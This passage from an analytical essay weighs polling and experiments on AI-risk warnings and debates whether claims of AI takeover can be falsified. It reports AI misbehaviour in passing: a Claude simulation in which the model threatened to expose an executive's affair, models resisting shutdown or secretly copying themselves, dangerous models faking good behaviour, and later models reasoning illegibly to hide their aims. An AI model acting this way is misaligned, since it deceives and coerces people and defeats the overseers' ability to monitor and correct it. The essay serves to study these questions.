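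The headlines about existential risk did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. (A rise of 0.28 is what we'd see if 28 people in 100 moved up one step and nobody else moved.) The same headlines had these effects on ratings of immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
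|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant they would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would probably look significant by luck even if all were false. After they corrected for this, the drop of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and it didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. Only the rise of 0.18 remained significant, and it is evidence against distraction. Part of that rise may have come simply from being reminded of AI, since the control group read nothing.

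Ratings are weaker evidence about how attention and money are divided, because a participant can give every harm the top score, while newspapers have limited space and regulators have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the result as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open how such stories affect political agendas, research funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

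The warnings have reached people who control budgets. The philosopher Huw Price notes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the White House and Downing Street had both taken up existential risk by 2023. But to show that this attention distracted from present harms, someone would have to identify a grant, hearing or inspector that efforts to address those harms lost as a result.

Whether a warning distracts people may depend on how vague it is. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) grants that a warning could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly plays down current harms. A warning that machines will rule us one day, so parole software isn't worth worrying about, meets all three conditions. The account by Kulveit and colleagues meets none of them, because it begins with companies that replace workers to keep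 up with their competitors. Hoes and Gilardi compared kinds of harm, so their experiments can't show whether an abstract warning distracts people more than a detailed one.

### Does a frightening text change minds?

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages to read and asked them about AI before and afterwards. The final sample was 815 people, after excluding those who did badly on a reading test. The researchers mainly wanted to test the effect of describing AI in human terms, as BGR did when it said Facebook's bots had developed their own language. Some people read articles saying that AI models "think" and make decisions, while others read the same articles with such language edited out.

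The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They found positive evidence of no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including whom people held responsible when AI caused harm. The result for the other measure was inconclusive. So this experiment doesn't support the worry that humanlike verbs hide the people behind a decision, although small effects could still build up over years of reading.

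Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32. Although they had just read about machines seeking power, they also agreed slightly less with statements about humans losing control.

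The questions probably explain this. Before reading, people rated statements that are easy to accept, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they rated more alarming ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group only with itself, and call the result on control inconclusive. But they assigned the packets at random, and their published averages allow a rough comparison with everyone else:

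| Change after reading | Doomsday packet | The four other packets |
|---|---|---|
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

Agreement about losing control fell in every group, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers, who were between 0.15 and 0.61 points more worried about it than the others. This is only a hint, because there were only 97 readers and the other packets may also have affected people's views. An explanation of how Netflix recommends films, for example, may reassure people.

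The Doomsday readers did not change their expectations about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other workers. This suggests that the packet changed particular beliefs and didn't just make people gloomier about AI in general.

Kestin and Soares surveyed a live audience before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience followed with its own. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't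 change it.

People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and none raised them. Agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, though it started too high to rise much.

The audience was unusual in that its median estimate before Soares spoke was already around 50%, while AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. There was also no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of sitting in a sympathetic audience and answering the same question twice. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if many of them left unconvinced, the true change was smaller. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose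 to come and may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, which is another reason to be a little cautious.

The event is decent evidence that an hour of detailed argument can shift the views of some willing listeners. It doesn't show how a headline would have affected them, or whether any of them did anything about AI afterward.

### Resignation

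None of these studies measured fatalism directly. The closest result is the Doomsday readers' loss of confidence in safety testing. According to Witte's theory, people give up when they become more afraid and less sure that anything helps. But the Doomsday readers might also conclude that companies shouldn't build systems that nobody can test, which would be a reason to write to a senator. Hou and colleagues didn't ask people what they wanted done.

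Polls also show some signs of resignation. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) cites an Ipsos poll from March in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% agreed with both. This isn't necessarily fatalism, since someone can want AI development to slow down and still see a need to keep up with it in the meantime.

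People's views of government are similarly mixed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that only 36% of voters were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, down from 39% in 2023. Yet in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little. Many people apparently want the government to act but doubt that it can do so well. That position is discouraging, but people who had given up entirely would have little reason to complain about inaction.

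A person can also think AI is unstoppable without fearing it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican from Albuquerque, told the Associated Press that AI progresses fast on its own once it has started, and that the speed doesn't bother her.

### Vague warnings against specific ones

No published experiment seems to compare a vague warning of AI takeover with a specific one. In related work, *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a program that helps people write a story about how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives, and compares this with a ready-made story. The personal version made the risk feel closer. In one experiment, however, some people reported focusing on a personal predicament and losing sight of the policy, which concerned science funding. A vivid takeover story could similarly lead readers to remember the killer drone and forget who had the authority to buy it.

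Clearer Thinking's comparison of short and long descriptions, with its difference of 0.14 points, is closer to what we need. But a study with about 200 people in each group would often miss a real difference of that size. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

Here *d* is the difference that researchers want to detect and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A study of this size has about an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. If *s* is one point, a difference of 0.14 requires about 800 people in each group, and a difference of 0.1 requires 1,600.

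A polling firm could easily test this. It could show one group the sentence "AI may take over and threaten humanity", another group half a page on how a general might stage a coup with loyal drones, and a third group something unrelated. Ratings of concern wouldn't be enough, because the vague sentence might frighten people as much as the detailed account. The firm should also ask people to divide a fixed budget among several remedies, and ask a month later whether they had done anything. If vagueness does harm, the harm would probably show up in how people divided the budget.

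### What the polls of autumn 2026 can tell us

The polls that politicians now quote were taken during weeks of heavy news about AI, including the break-in at Hugging Face, the resignation at Anthropic and the industry's calls for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 55% said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

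Similar majorities existed before the news, so we can't conclude that it mobilised people. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. In January 2026, according to RealClearPolling, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported a figure of 63% a month later, almost the same as the 64% in October.

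Even the comparison between February and October is imprecise, because 16% in Pew's survey said they weren't sure, while the three answers reported from the October poll add up to 99%. If Pew had pressed those 16% for an answer, the share saying AI is moving too fast could have been anywhere from 63% to 79%. So that share may have stayed level or even fallen between the two polls.

Reuters/Ipsos did ask one question in both August and September, and the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%. If both polls had a margin of error of three points, the margin for the difference is about 4.2 points (3 × √2), so the rise could be chance. YouGov reported in September that concern was rising quickly, which suggests that some questions detect changes that others don't.

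Even a clear jump would not be evidence about the effect of *wording*, because in the same few weeks people heard about an actual break-in, a resignation, several detailed arguments and many vague ones. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about a slowdown, but people who already worry about AI may be more likely to follow such news.

### Which remedy follows from which fear?

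Suppose a senator accepts that most voters are worried about AI and wants to help them. What she should propose depends on what they are worried about:

| Fear | Remedies that fit it | A danger they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Labour policy, such as wage insurance and retraining | An AI agent that escapes from a test |
| Misuse by criminals or hostile states | Limits on who can use the most capable models, and protection against theft | A misaligned system used by approved customers |
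| Misaligned AI agents | Testing before release, or a pause in development | A general whose AI does exactly what he asks |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | Limits on concentrated power, such as divided authority over military AI | Self-driving trucks that replace drivers |

Some of the remedies conflict. Restricting the best models to a few approved users keeps them away from criminals but gives those users the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about. A pause in developing new models might prevent a dangerous one but do nothing for a clerk whose employer already has a model that can replace her.

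The senator couldn't settle the matter by asking experts, because they disagree about which risks are most concerning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose the three risks that most concerned them from a list of 24. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer, followed by 23.5% who chose the centralisation of power.

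Because "AI" can stand for any of these fears, people with different remedies can cite the same poll as support. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* presented the 72% from 2023 as support for slowing down new AI, which its writer had already argued for. In the same article, Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, supported regulating existing AI by citing the poll's finding that 82% didn't trust companies to regulate themselves. She complained that companies ask for rules on future, more powerful models but leave out the products they already sell.

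The AI Policy Institute has also presented its own results in different ways. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported in 2023 that 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* in 2024, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, said that voters didn't see stopping AI development as an option and overwhelmingly wanted guardrails. A voter can consistently want better medical AI and no superintelligence, but these results don't help lawmakers decide where one ends and the other begins.

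Some survey questions combine two remedies. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". Someone who cared about only one of these could easily say yes.

The word "control" is just as flexible. About 8 in 10 people in the October poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* uses the word partly to mean businesses owning the models and data they use, which would do little to address fears of a machine revolt. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that research on loss of control often doesn't define control.

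In the October poll, about 80% of Americans called job loss a high priority for the government, and about 80% said the same of losing control, so at least about 60% must have called both a high priority. Americans therefore aren't divided into one camp that fears for jobs and another that fears losing control. The poll doesn't show which they would put first if Congress had time for only one bill.

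People agree less once a pollster names a specific measure. Fox News found in May 2026 that voters largely agreed on the need for regulation, but split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently. That choice matters much more for a pause than for wage insurance, because a dangerous system could come from a country that hadn't paused.

Some of the majority may be worried about electricity rather than anything that AI itself does. In a poll cited by RealClearPolling, 21% named job loss as their biggest concern, while 29% named higher electricity costs and 24% named blackouts, two problems that building more power stations could ease.

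### When an imprecise alarm is enough

Governments can't always wait until they know exactly what will go wrong. Price's "big bang, low bar" principle is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. In the simplest case, a precaution that costs *C* and would entirely prevent a loss *L* is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*.

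Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a rough standard, and treats that rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy the species. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction is 38,000 times as high, though the comparison is loose because a flight lasts a few hours and the forecast covers decades. Price considers the objection that this reasoning would let anyone with a sufficiently horrible story stop anything. He answers that we should rely on people with expertise, and that some of them give probabilities for an AI disaster that are far from tiny.

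This is a good argument for taking a vague warning seriously, but a weaker one for any particular remedy, because most precautions address only some of the dangers that the warning covers. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe by any route and *r* is the share of that risk a precaution removes, it is worth taking when

p × r × L > C

Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and limits on access would stop 80% of the misuse. The limits would reduce the total risk by 4 percentage points if misuse accounts for half of it, but by only 0.8 points if misuse accounts for a tenth.

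If a precaution works against several dangers, its benefit depends less on how the risk is divided among them. Keeping AI agents off computers they don't need would help whether a criminal had sent them there or they were pursuing aims of their own. Price also quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible. Chest pain is a vague symptom, but doctors act on it at once because they have quick tests that narrow down the cause.

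His main historical example, the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, is about a different problem. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. The warning was precise, so the case is evidence that people should listen to their engineers, not that vague alarms work.

The SARS outbreak of 2003 is a better example of acting before knowing the details. On 12 March the World Health Organization issued a global alert about a severe pneumonia of unknown cause. Hospitals isolated patients and officials traced their contacts for weeks before the organisation confirmed, on 16 April, that a new coronavirus was responsible. By July the outbreak was under control. The alert described the symptoms and where the cases were, so a nurse could work out which patients to isolate. An official who hears only that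 AI may take over has no such way to decide which systems to restrict.

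## Can the claim that AI might take over be proved wrong?

Critics of the fear of AI takeover say that it isn't *falsifiable*, which means that no possible observation would show it to be wrong. The SARS alert of 2003, by contrast, was falsifiable, because the World Health Organization would have had to withdraw it if laboratories had found ordinary influenza in every patient. Most of these critics have a sudden takeover in mind, especially one that ends in extinction.

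Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose fund, according to TIME, backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) asked people who expect AI to kill everyone: "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how we could tell that we were getting into a danger zone. He complained that the only answer he usually got was that he couldn't prove AI won't kill everyone.

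In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the case made in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is unfalsifiable. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory of AI training that makes predictions about existing systems, and admit it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily companies would get chatbots to act friendly, and later said their theory had always allowed for it.

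Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has good grounds for putting a number on the risk of extinction through AI. Forecasters can usually defend a probability by counting similar cases, as car insurers do, or by deriving it from a well-tested model. They argue that neither method works here, because nothing like it has happened and nobody has a reliable model of how AI and its regulation will develop. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Their reasons were much like anyone else's speculation, for example that AI might accidentally wipe us out by cooling the planet to make computers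 run faster.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts such numbers with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662. He found that about 36 of every 100 children died before their sixth birthday, and anyone with the same records could check his sums.

### Three wordings of one fear

Whether an observation could refute the fear of an AI takeover depends on how someone states it. For example, a person who has read Yudkowsky and Soares might worry about a sudden takeover.

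Someone might say, "AI will one day take over." If it hasn't happened by the end of 2035, she can say it will happen later. No observation contradicts her, because she gave no date. Years without a takeover could still lower her confidence if she says roughly when she expects one. For example, she might think a takeover has a 50% chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, is equally likely in each of the next 100 years. After ten years without one, she should lower her 50% to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95). If she won't say anything about when, she needn't lower her confidence, however many years pass without a takeover.

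She might instead say, "AI will take over by the end of 2035." This can be proved wrong, because on 1 January 2036 we could check whether it had happened. But we'd have to wait more than nine years for the answer, and it would be useful only if she turned out to be wrong. If she was right, AI would have either killed everyone or left people alive but unable to do much about it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this problem, and write that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

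Or she might say, "AI *might* take over by the end of 2035." This asserts a probability, which one outcome can't refute. Suppose she means 10%. If humans are still in charge in 2036, she can truthfully say she gave that a 90% chance. If AI did take over, a sceptic who had said 0.1% could likewise reply that unlikely things sometimes happen.

The outcome would still be some evidence about whose forecast was better. Nora's forecast gives humans a 90% chance of staying in charge, and the sceptic's gives them 99.9%. If humans were still in charge in 2036, the odds in favour of Nora's forecast would fall by only about a tenth. A takeover would multiply those odds by 100. If she had said "might" without giving a number, we couldn't calculate either change.

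Weather forecasters face the same difficulty with any single day, but we can check whether it rained on about a tenth of the days to which they gave a 10% chance. We can't do this for takeovers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we couldn't judge Nora by her forecasts of other rare events either. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first would score better, we'd need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. So a person could keep giving a 1% chance to one-in-a-million events without anyone finding out.

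That is too pessimistic, because their two forecasters predict different events, most with probabilities well above 1%, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the difference on the rare ones. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation for the first scoring rule reduces the hundred million to about a hundred thousand, of which only the thousand or so rare events would matter. A simpler check would be to collect 300 unrelated events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If his probabilities are right, about three should happen, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If none happened, there would be good reason to suspect him of exaggerating.

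But passing this check wouldn't show that he is right about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who predicts elections very well and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. His record with elections gives us no reason to expect aliens. This argument is better than the one about a hundred million forecasts, and it applies equally to a forecaster who says the risk from AI is tiny.

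Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for such events can still be useful for policy. She discloses that she works for the forecasting site Metaculus. She lists accountability as one advantage, since we can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for forecasts of AI milestones. If Nora forecast milestones for each year until 2035, we could judge her record before the date of the takeover, though we'd learn more about her grasp of AI's abilities than about whether AI would turn on us.

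### Testing the parts

People who share Nora's fear have a more direct reply, which is that an argument about a unique event can have parts that we can test now. A commenter on *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* points to Carlsmith's chain of premises as an example. Nora could build her 10% in the same way. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that somebody builds a sufficiently capable AI system by 2035, a 50% chance that such a system would seek power against its developers' wishes, and a 40% chance that nobody would stop it:

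0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1

Each number assumes the previous steps have happened. If research persuaded her that such systems would seek power only a quarter of the time, her total would fall to 5%, and evidence would have changed her mind before 2036. The same commenter concedes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would have been more impressive if it had contained bold near-term predictions that came true.

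Narayanan and Kapoor's own exception supports this reply, because it shows that an unprecedented event can have a well-founded probability. They accept that we can estimate the risk of extinction from an asteroid, although nobody has seen one end a civilisation. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming.

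But a catalogue of small impacts wouldn't be much use without a rule that relates small impacts to large ones. Nora has no such rule for AI. Even if researchers measured exactly how often today's models disobey an order to shut down, she'd still have to guess how a far more capable model would respond.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this guess will always be a poor one. They argue that AI is too weak to kill us before a certain point, and that after it, any method for keeping AI safe has to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp break. They compare future AI systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They think AI will spend some time at this middle stage, when it can resist control in some situations but not in others, and that people will notice the failures and correct them. They cite the improvement from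 GPT-1 to GPT-5 in how well OpenAI's models follow instructions.

If they are right about the middle stage, Andreessen will get his tests, because some failures will be serious enough to learn from and small enough to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow up, they will one day act together and kill their owners. But this answer assumes that the owners couldn't have learned anything useful from watching the young dragons, which is what the two sides disagree about.

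Barnett and colleagues also point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that its training didn't cover, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. They wrote this in November 2025, before the AI agent incidents of 2026. In a line-by-line reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers that no known model could survive without humans or take over, and that a model that doesn't expect to succeed may not try. This is a fair point, because the lack of attempts by models that couldn't succeed doesn't prove that they wouldn't try if they could.

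S.K.'s reply would be stronger if it specified how capable a model must be before its good behaviour starts to count. If the model must already be able to take over, the test is again one whose result nobody could use, and Barnett and colleagues' charge is justified. If the threshold is instead a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and stay hidden for a month, researchers can test for that ability and then see how the model behaves.

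### Is the opposite claim any easier to refute?

"AI will stay under control" is also hard to test. Strictly, it's easier to refute than "AI will one day take over", because a single takeover would disprove it. But a takeover is what we want to prevent, so the claim is no easier to test in practice. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% still accepts that AI might take over, so a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong, just as the absence of one wouldn't prove Nora wrong.

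Andreessen goes further than an estimate of 0.1%. He writes that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive", and that it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. It's hard to see what could refute this. If a model lied to its developers to avoid being replaced, he could reply that it was only running code. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, in notes on the essay, objects that Andreessen changes his description of AI to suit his argument. Andreessen calls AI tutors and companions infinitely compassionate but treats AI as just mathematics when he writes about danger, so he can explain any behaviour with one description or the other.

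A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a related objection. Narayanan and Kapoor call forecasts of existential risk unreliable, but they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can they tell which way a policy would move it? They promise to argue for their claim elsewhere, and they hold that the burden of proof lies on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle and may be a good reason not to ban something on weak evidence, but it doesn't make a low estimate of the risk any better founded than a high one.

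### When good and bad behaviour both count as confirmation

Barnett and colleagues' most serious complaint is that nothing an AI system does could count in its favour. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's claim to be friendly is "just not very much evidence" about what is going on inside it, since its makers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. He could be generous or planning to poison everyone, but they argue that it would be silly to suspect a plot without specific evidence of one.

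We trust the colleague partly because we know that hardly any of the millions of similar gifts were poisoned. We have no such record for minds more capable than our own, so we can't extend that confidence to them. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that we shouldn't suspect a plot merely because one is compatible with what we see.

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the rule that Yudkowsky and Soares would have to follow. Its first example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. The court took it as proof of guilt if an accused woman had led a bad life, but also if she had led a good one, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. People saw only half of this reasoning in any one trial, so they could easily miss the flaw.

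In symbols, let *H* be a claim and *E* a possible observation. P(*H*|*E*) is the probability that we'd give to *H* after seeing *E*. Then

P(*H*) = P(*H*|*E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H*|not *E*) × P(not *E*)

Our present confidence in a claim is an average of the confidence we would have after each possible result of a test, weighted by how likely that result is. An average can't be lower than both of its inputs, so if both possible results would make us more confident, we should already be more confident now.

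Suppose a company gives its newest model a chance to copy itself secretly to an outside computer, and watches whether it tries. Nora still gives a 10% chance to a sudden takeover by the end of 2035, so her odds are 1 to 9. To update her odds after the test, we multiply them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the test's result if a takeover is coming divided by its probability if one isn't.

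Say she expects an attempt with a probability of 60% if a takeover is coming and 20% if it isn't. An attempt has a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3, which changes her odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The absence of an attempt has a ratio of 40/80 = 0.5, which changes them to 0.5 to 9, or about 5%. The table compares this with two other views she might take:

| What Nora thinks of the test | Chance of an attempt if a takeover is coming | Chance of an attempt if it isn't | Her 10% after an attempt | Her 10% after no attempt |
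|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models often give themselves away | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5.3% |
| The test can't tell them apart | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Dangerous models hide unusually well | 5% | 20% | 2.7% | 11.7% |

All of these views are consistent, but none of them lets her become more worried whichever result she sees. For that, both an attempt and the absence of one would have to be more likely if a takeover is coming than if one isn't. But the two chances add up to 100% in either case, so they can't both be higher.

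Nora therefore can't count both good behaviour and an escape attempt as evidence for her view. If she counts an escape attempt as a warning, she has to find good behaviour at least slightly reassuring. If she thinks good behaviour is worthless as evidence because any dangerous model would fake it, she can't use an escape attempt in the same test as evidence for her view. And if she finds a perfect record suspicious, she should be relieved when a model makes a clumsy escape attempt. A model that gets caught has shown that it isn't yet good at hiding, so this last view has some merit, even though it sounds perverse.

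She can avoid some of these concessions by being more specific about what she saw. If the model behaved well but wrote in its reasoning that this was probably a test, she may reasonably be more worried than before. She'd then have to be a little less worried when a model behaves well and shows no sign of suspecting a test. Good behaviour can also make her more confident of a different claim, such as that *if* dangerous models exist, they are good at concealment, even as she comes to think a takeover less likely.

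The passage that Barnett and colleagues quote from Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't break Yudkowsky's rule. "Not very much evidence" is still some evidence, and under the rule many small pieces of reassurance can balance a few big warnings. But the small pieces ought to add up. Suppose that each friendly conversation is only 1% less likely if a takeover is coming. A thousand independent conversations would then divide Nora's odds of a takeover by more than 20,000. To avoid this conclusion, she has to argue that the conversations aren't independent, and she has a good case, since they all come from models with similar training. After ten chats with a well-trained salesman, another thousand won't tell us much more about what he privately thinks of the product. She would learn more from seeing how a model behaves in a new kind of situation, particularly one where it has more power.

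Yudkowsky's treatment of one piece of bad news is harder to defend. He and Soares list cases in which chatbots drove users to delusion or suicide as evidence that AI has "alien drives". S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying that companies may well get this problem under control, with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Yudkowsky has explained away the good news in advance. If he would be more worried if the companies failed, he has to be somewhat less worried if they succeed, even if only with patches.

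Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's list also includes a model that blackmailed someone and one that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that this is distinctly human behaviour, so it's better evidence for human drives than for alien ones. But companies train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, so almost anything a model does will resemble something a person once did or wrote about. S.K. cites an OpenAI model's fascination with spirals as a drive that really is alien. Unless both sides say beforehand what would count as alien, each can keep claiming the same incidents as evidence for its own view.

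S.K. also argues that human drives would not be reassuring, because keeping such an AI safe might be as hard as it would have been to keep the Germans from embracing Nazism. S.K. can consistently think that AI would be dangerous whether its drives were human or alien. But if S.K. became more worried on learning that the drives were alien, then learning that they were human should make S.K. less worried.

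### What would change their minds?

Several people in this dispute have named something that would change their view, but few have named anything we could observe soon.

Among the sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to saying what would change their minds. They discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance. They write that if they agreed with this forecast, they would support making the safe transition to such AI a global priority. They accept the 96% under Metaculus's definition, which is based on performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they think that definition is too weak to matter for policy. So a convincing forecast that AI will match people at real work should lead them to support that priority. They don't say what evidence would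 convince them of such a forecast, or that accepting it would make them expect a takeover.

In his discussion of killer AI, Andreessen doesn't say what would change his mind, although he asks his opponents what would change theirs. Barnett and colleagues don't say in their essay either. They complain that nobody catches AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which suggests that such a plot would count as some evidence against their view. But if a model did plot, they could call that human behaviour too, so it would help to know in advance whether they would.

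Yudkowsky has made predictions that people could check. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident one at each stage of his career. That may be a reason to rely less on his judgement, but a forecaster's past mistakes don't refute his latest claim. In the passages that Barnett and colleagues quote, he and Soares don't name any observation that would make them give up the claim that everyone dies.

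S.K. says their argument would fail only if extremely powerful AI were impossible, if developers could easily make it safe by testing weaker versions, or if safe behaviour carried over easily from one system to the next. We may never be able to show that such AI is impossible, but each time a company builds a new model, we can look for evidence on whether safe behaviour carries over. S.K. should become less worried if methods that worked on the old model keep working without changes, and Barnett and colleagues should become more worried if those methods keep failing.

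The AI Futures Project makes the most concrete statement. Its scenario, *AI 2027*, ends badly in one of its two versions. Many current models write out their reasoning in English before they answer, but in the bad version, later models reason in a form that people can't read, which makes it easier for them to hide their aims. S.K. quotes the forecasters as saying that the first AI systems to automate AI research might still think in "mostly-faithful" English. In that case, they write, misalignment would be much easier to notice, and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". S.K. doubts that this will happen. But researchers can check whether a model reasons in English, and they can partly check whether that reasoning is faithful by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes too.

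## What would a testable version of the claim say?

The AI Futures Project can say what would make its forecasters more hopeful because their scenario is so detailed. Someone who says only that robots will take over gives us nothing so definite to look for. To make the claim testable, they would have to fill seven slots:

- the actor: one AI system, several acting together, a person who commands AI, or nobody in particular
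- what the actor takes: a country's army, say, or people's influence over their government
- the route: how the actor gets it
- the threshold: how much has to change hands before we call it a takeover
- the time window: by what date it happens, and how quickly
- reversibility: whether people could take back what they lost, and at what cost
- the observations that would count against the claim, preferably before the time is up

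Nora's claim that AI will take over by the end of 2035 gives a time window but leaves out most of the other details a testable claim needs. Many published accounts have similar gaps. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 of the 40 had an outcome concrete enough for even a rough estimate of the economic damage. Without a usable definition, they warn, people may raise false alarms over minor failures and miss the early signs of a serious one.

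### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave more of the details needed for a testable claim than most writers do. He broke the fear of power-seeking AI into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
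| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
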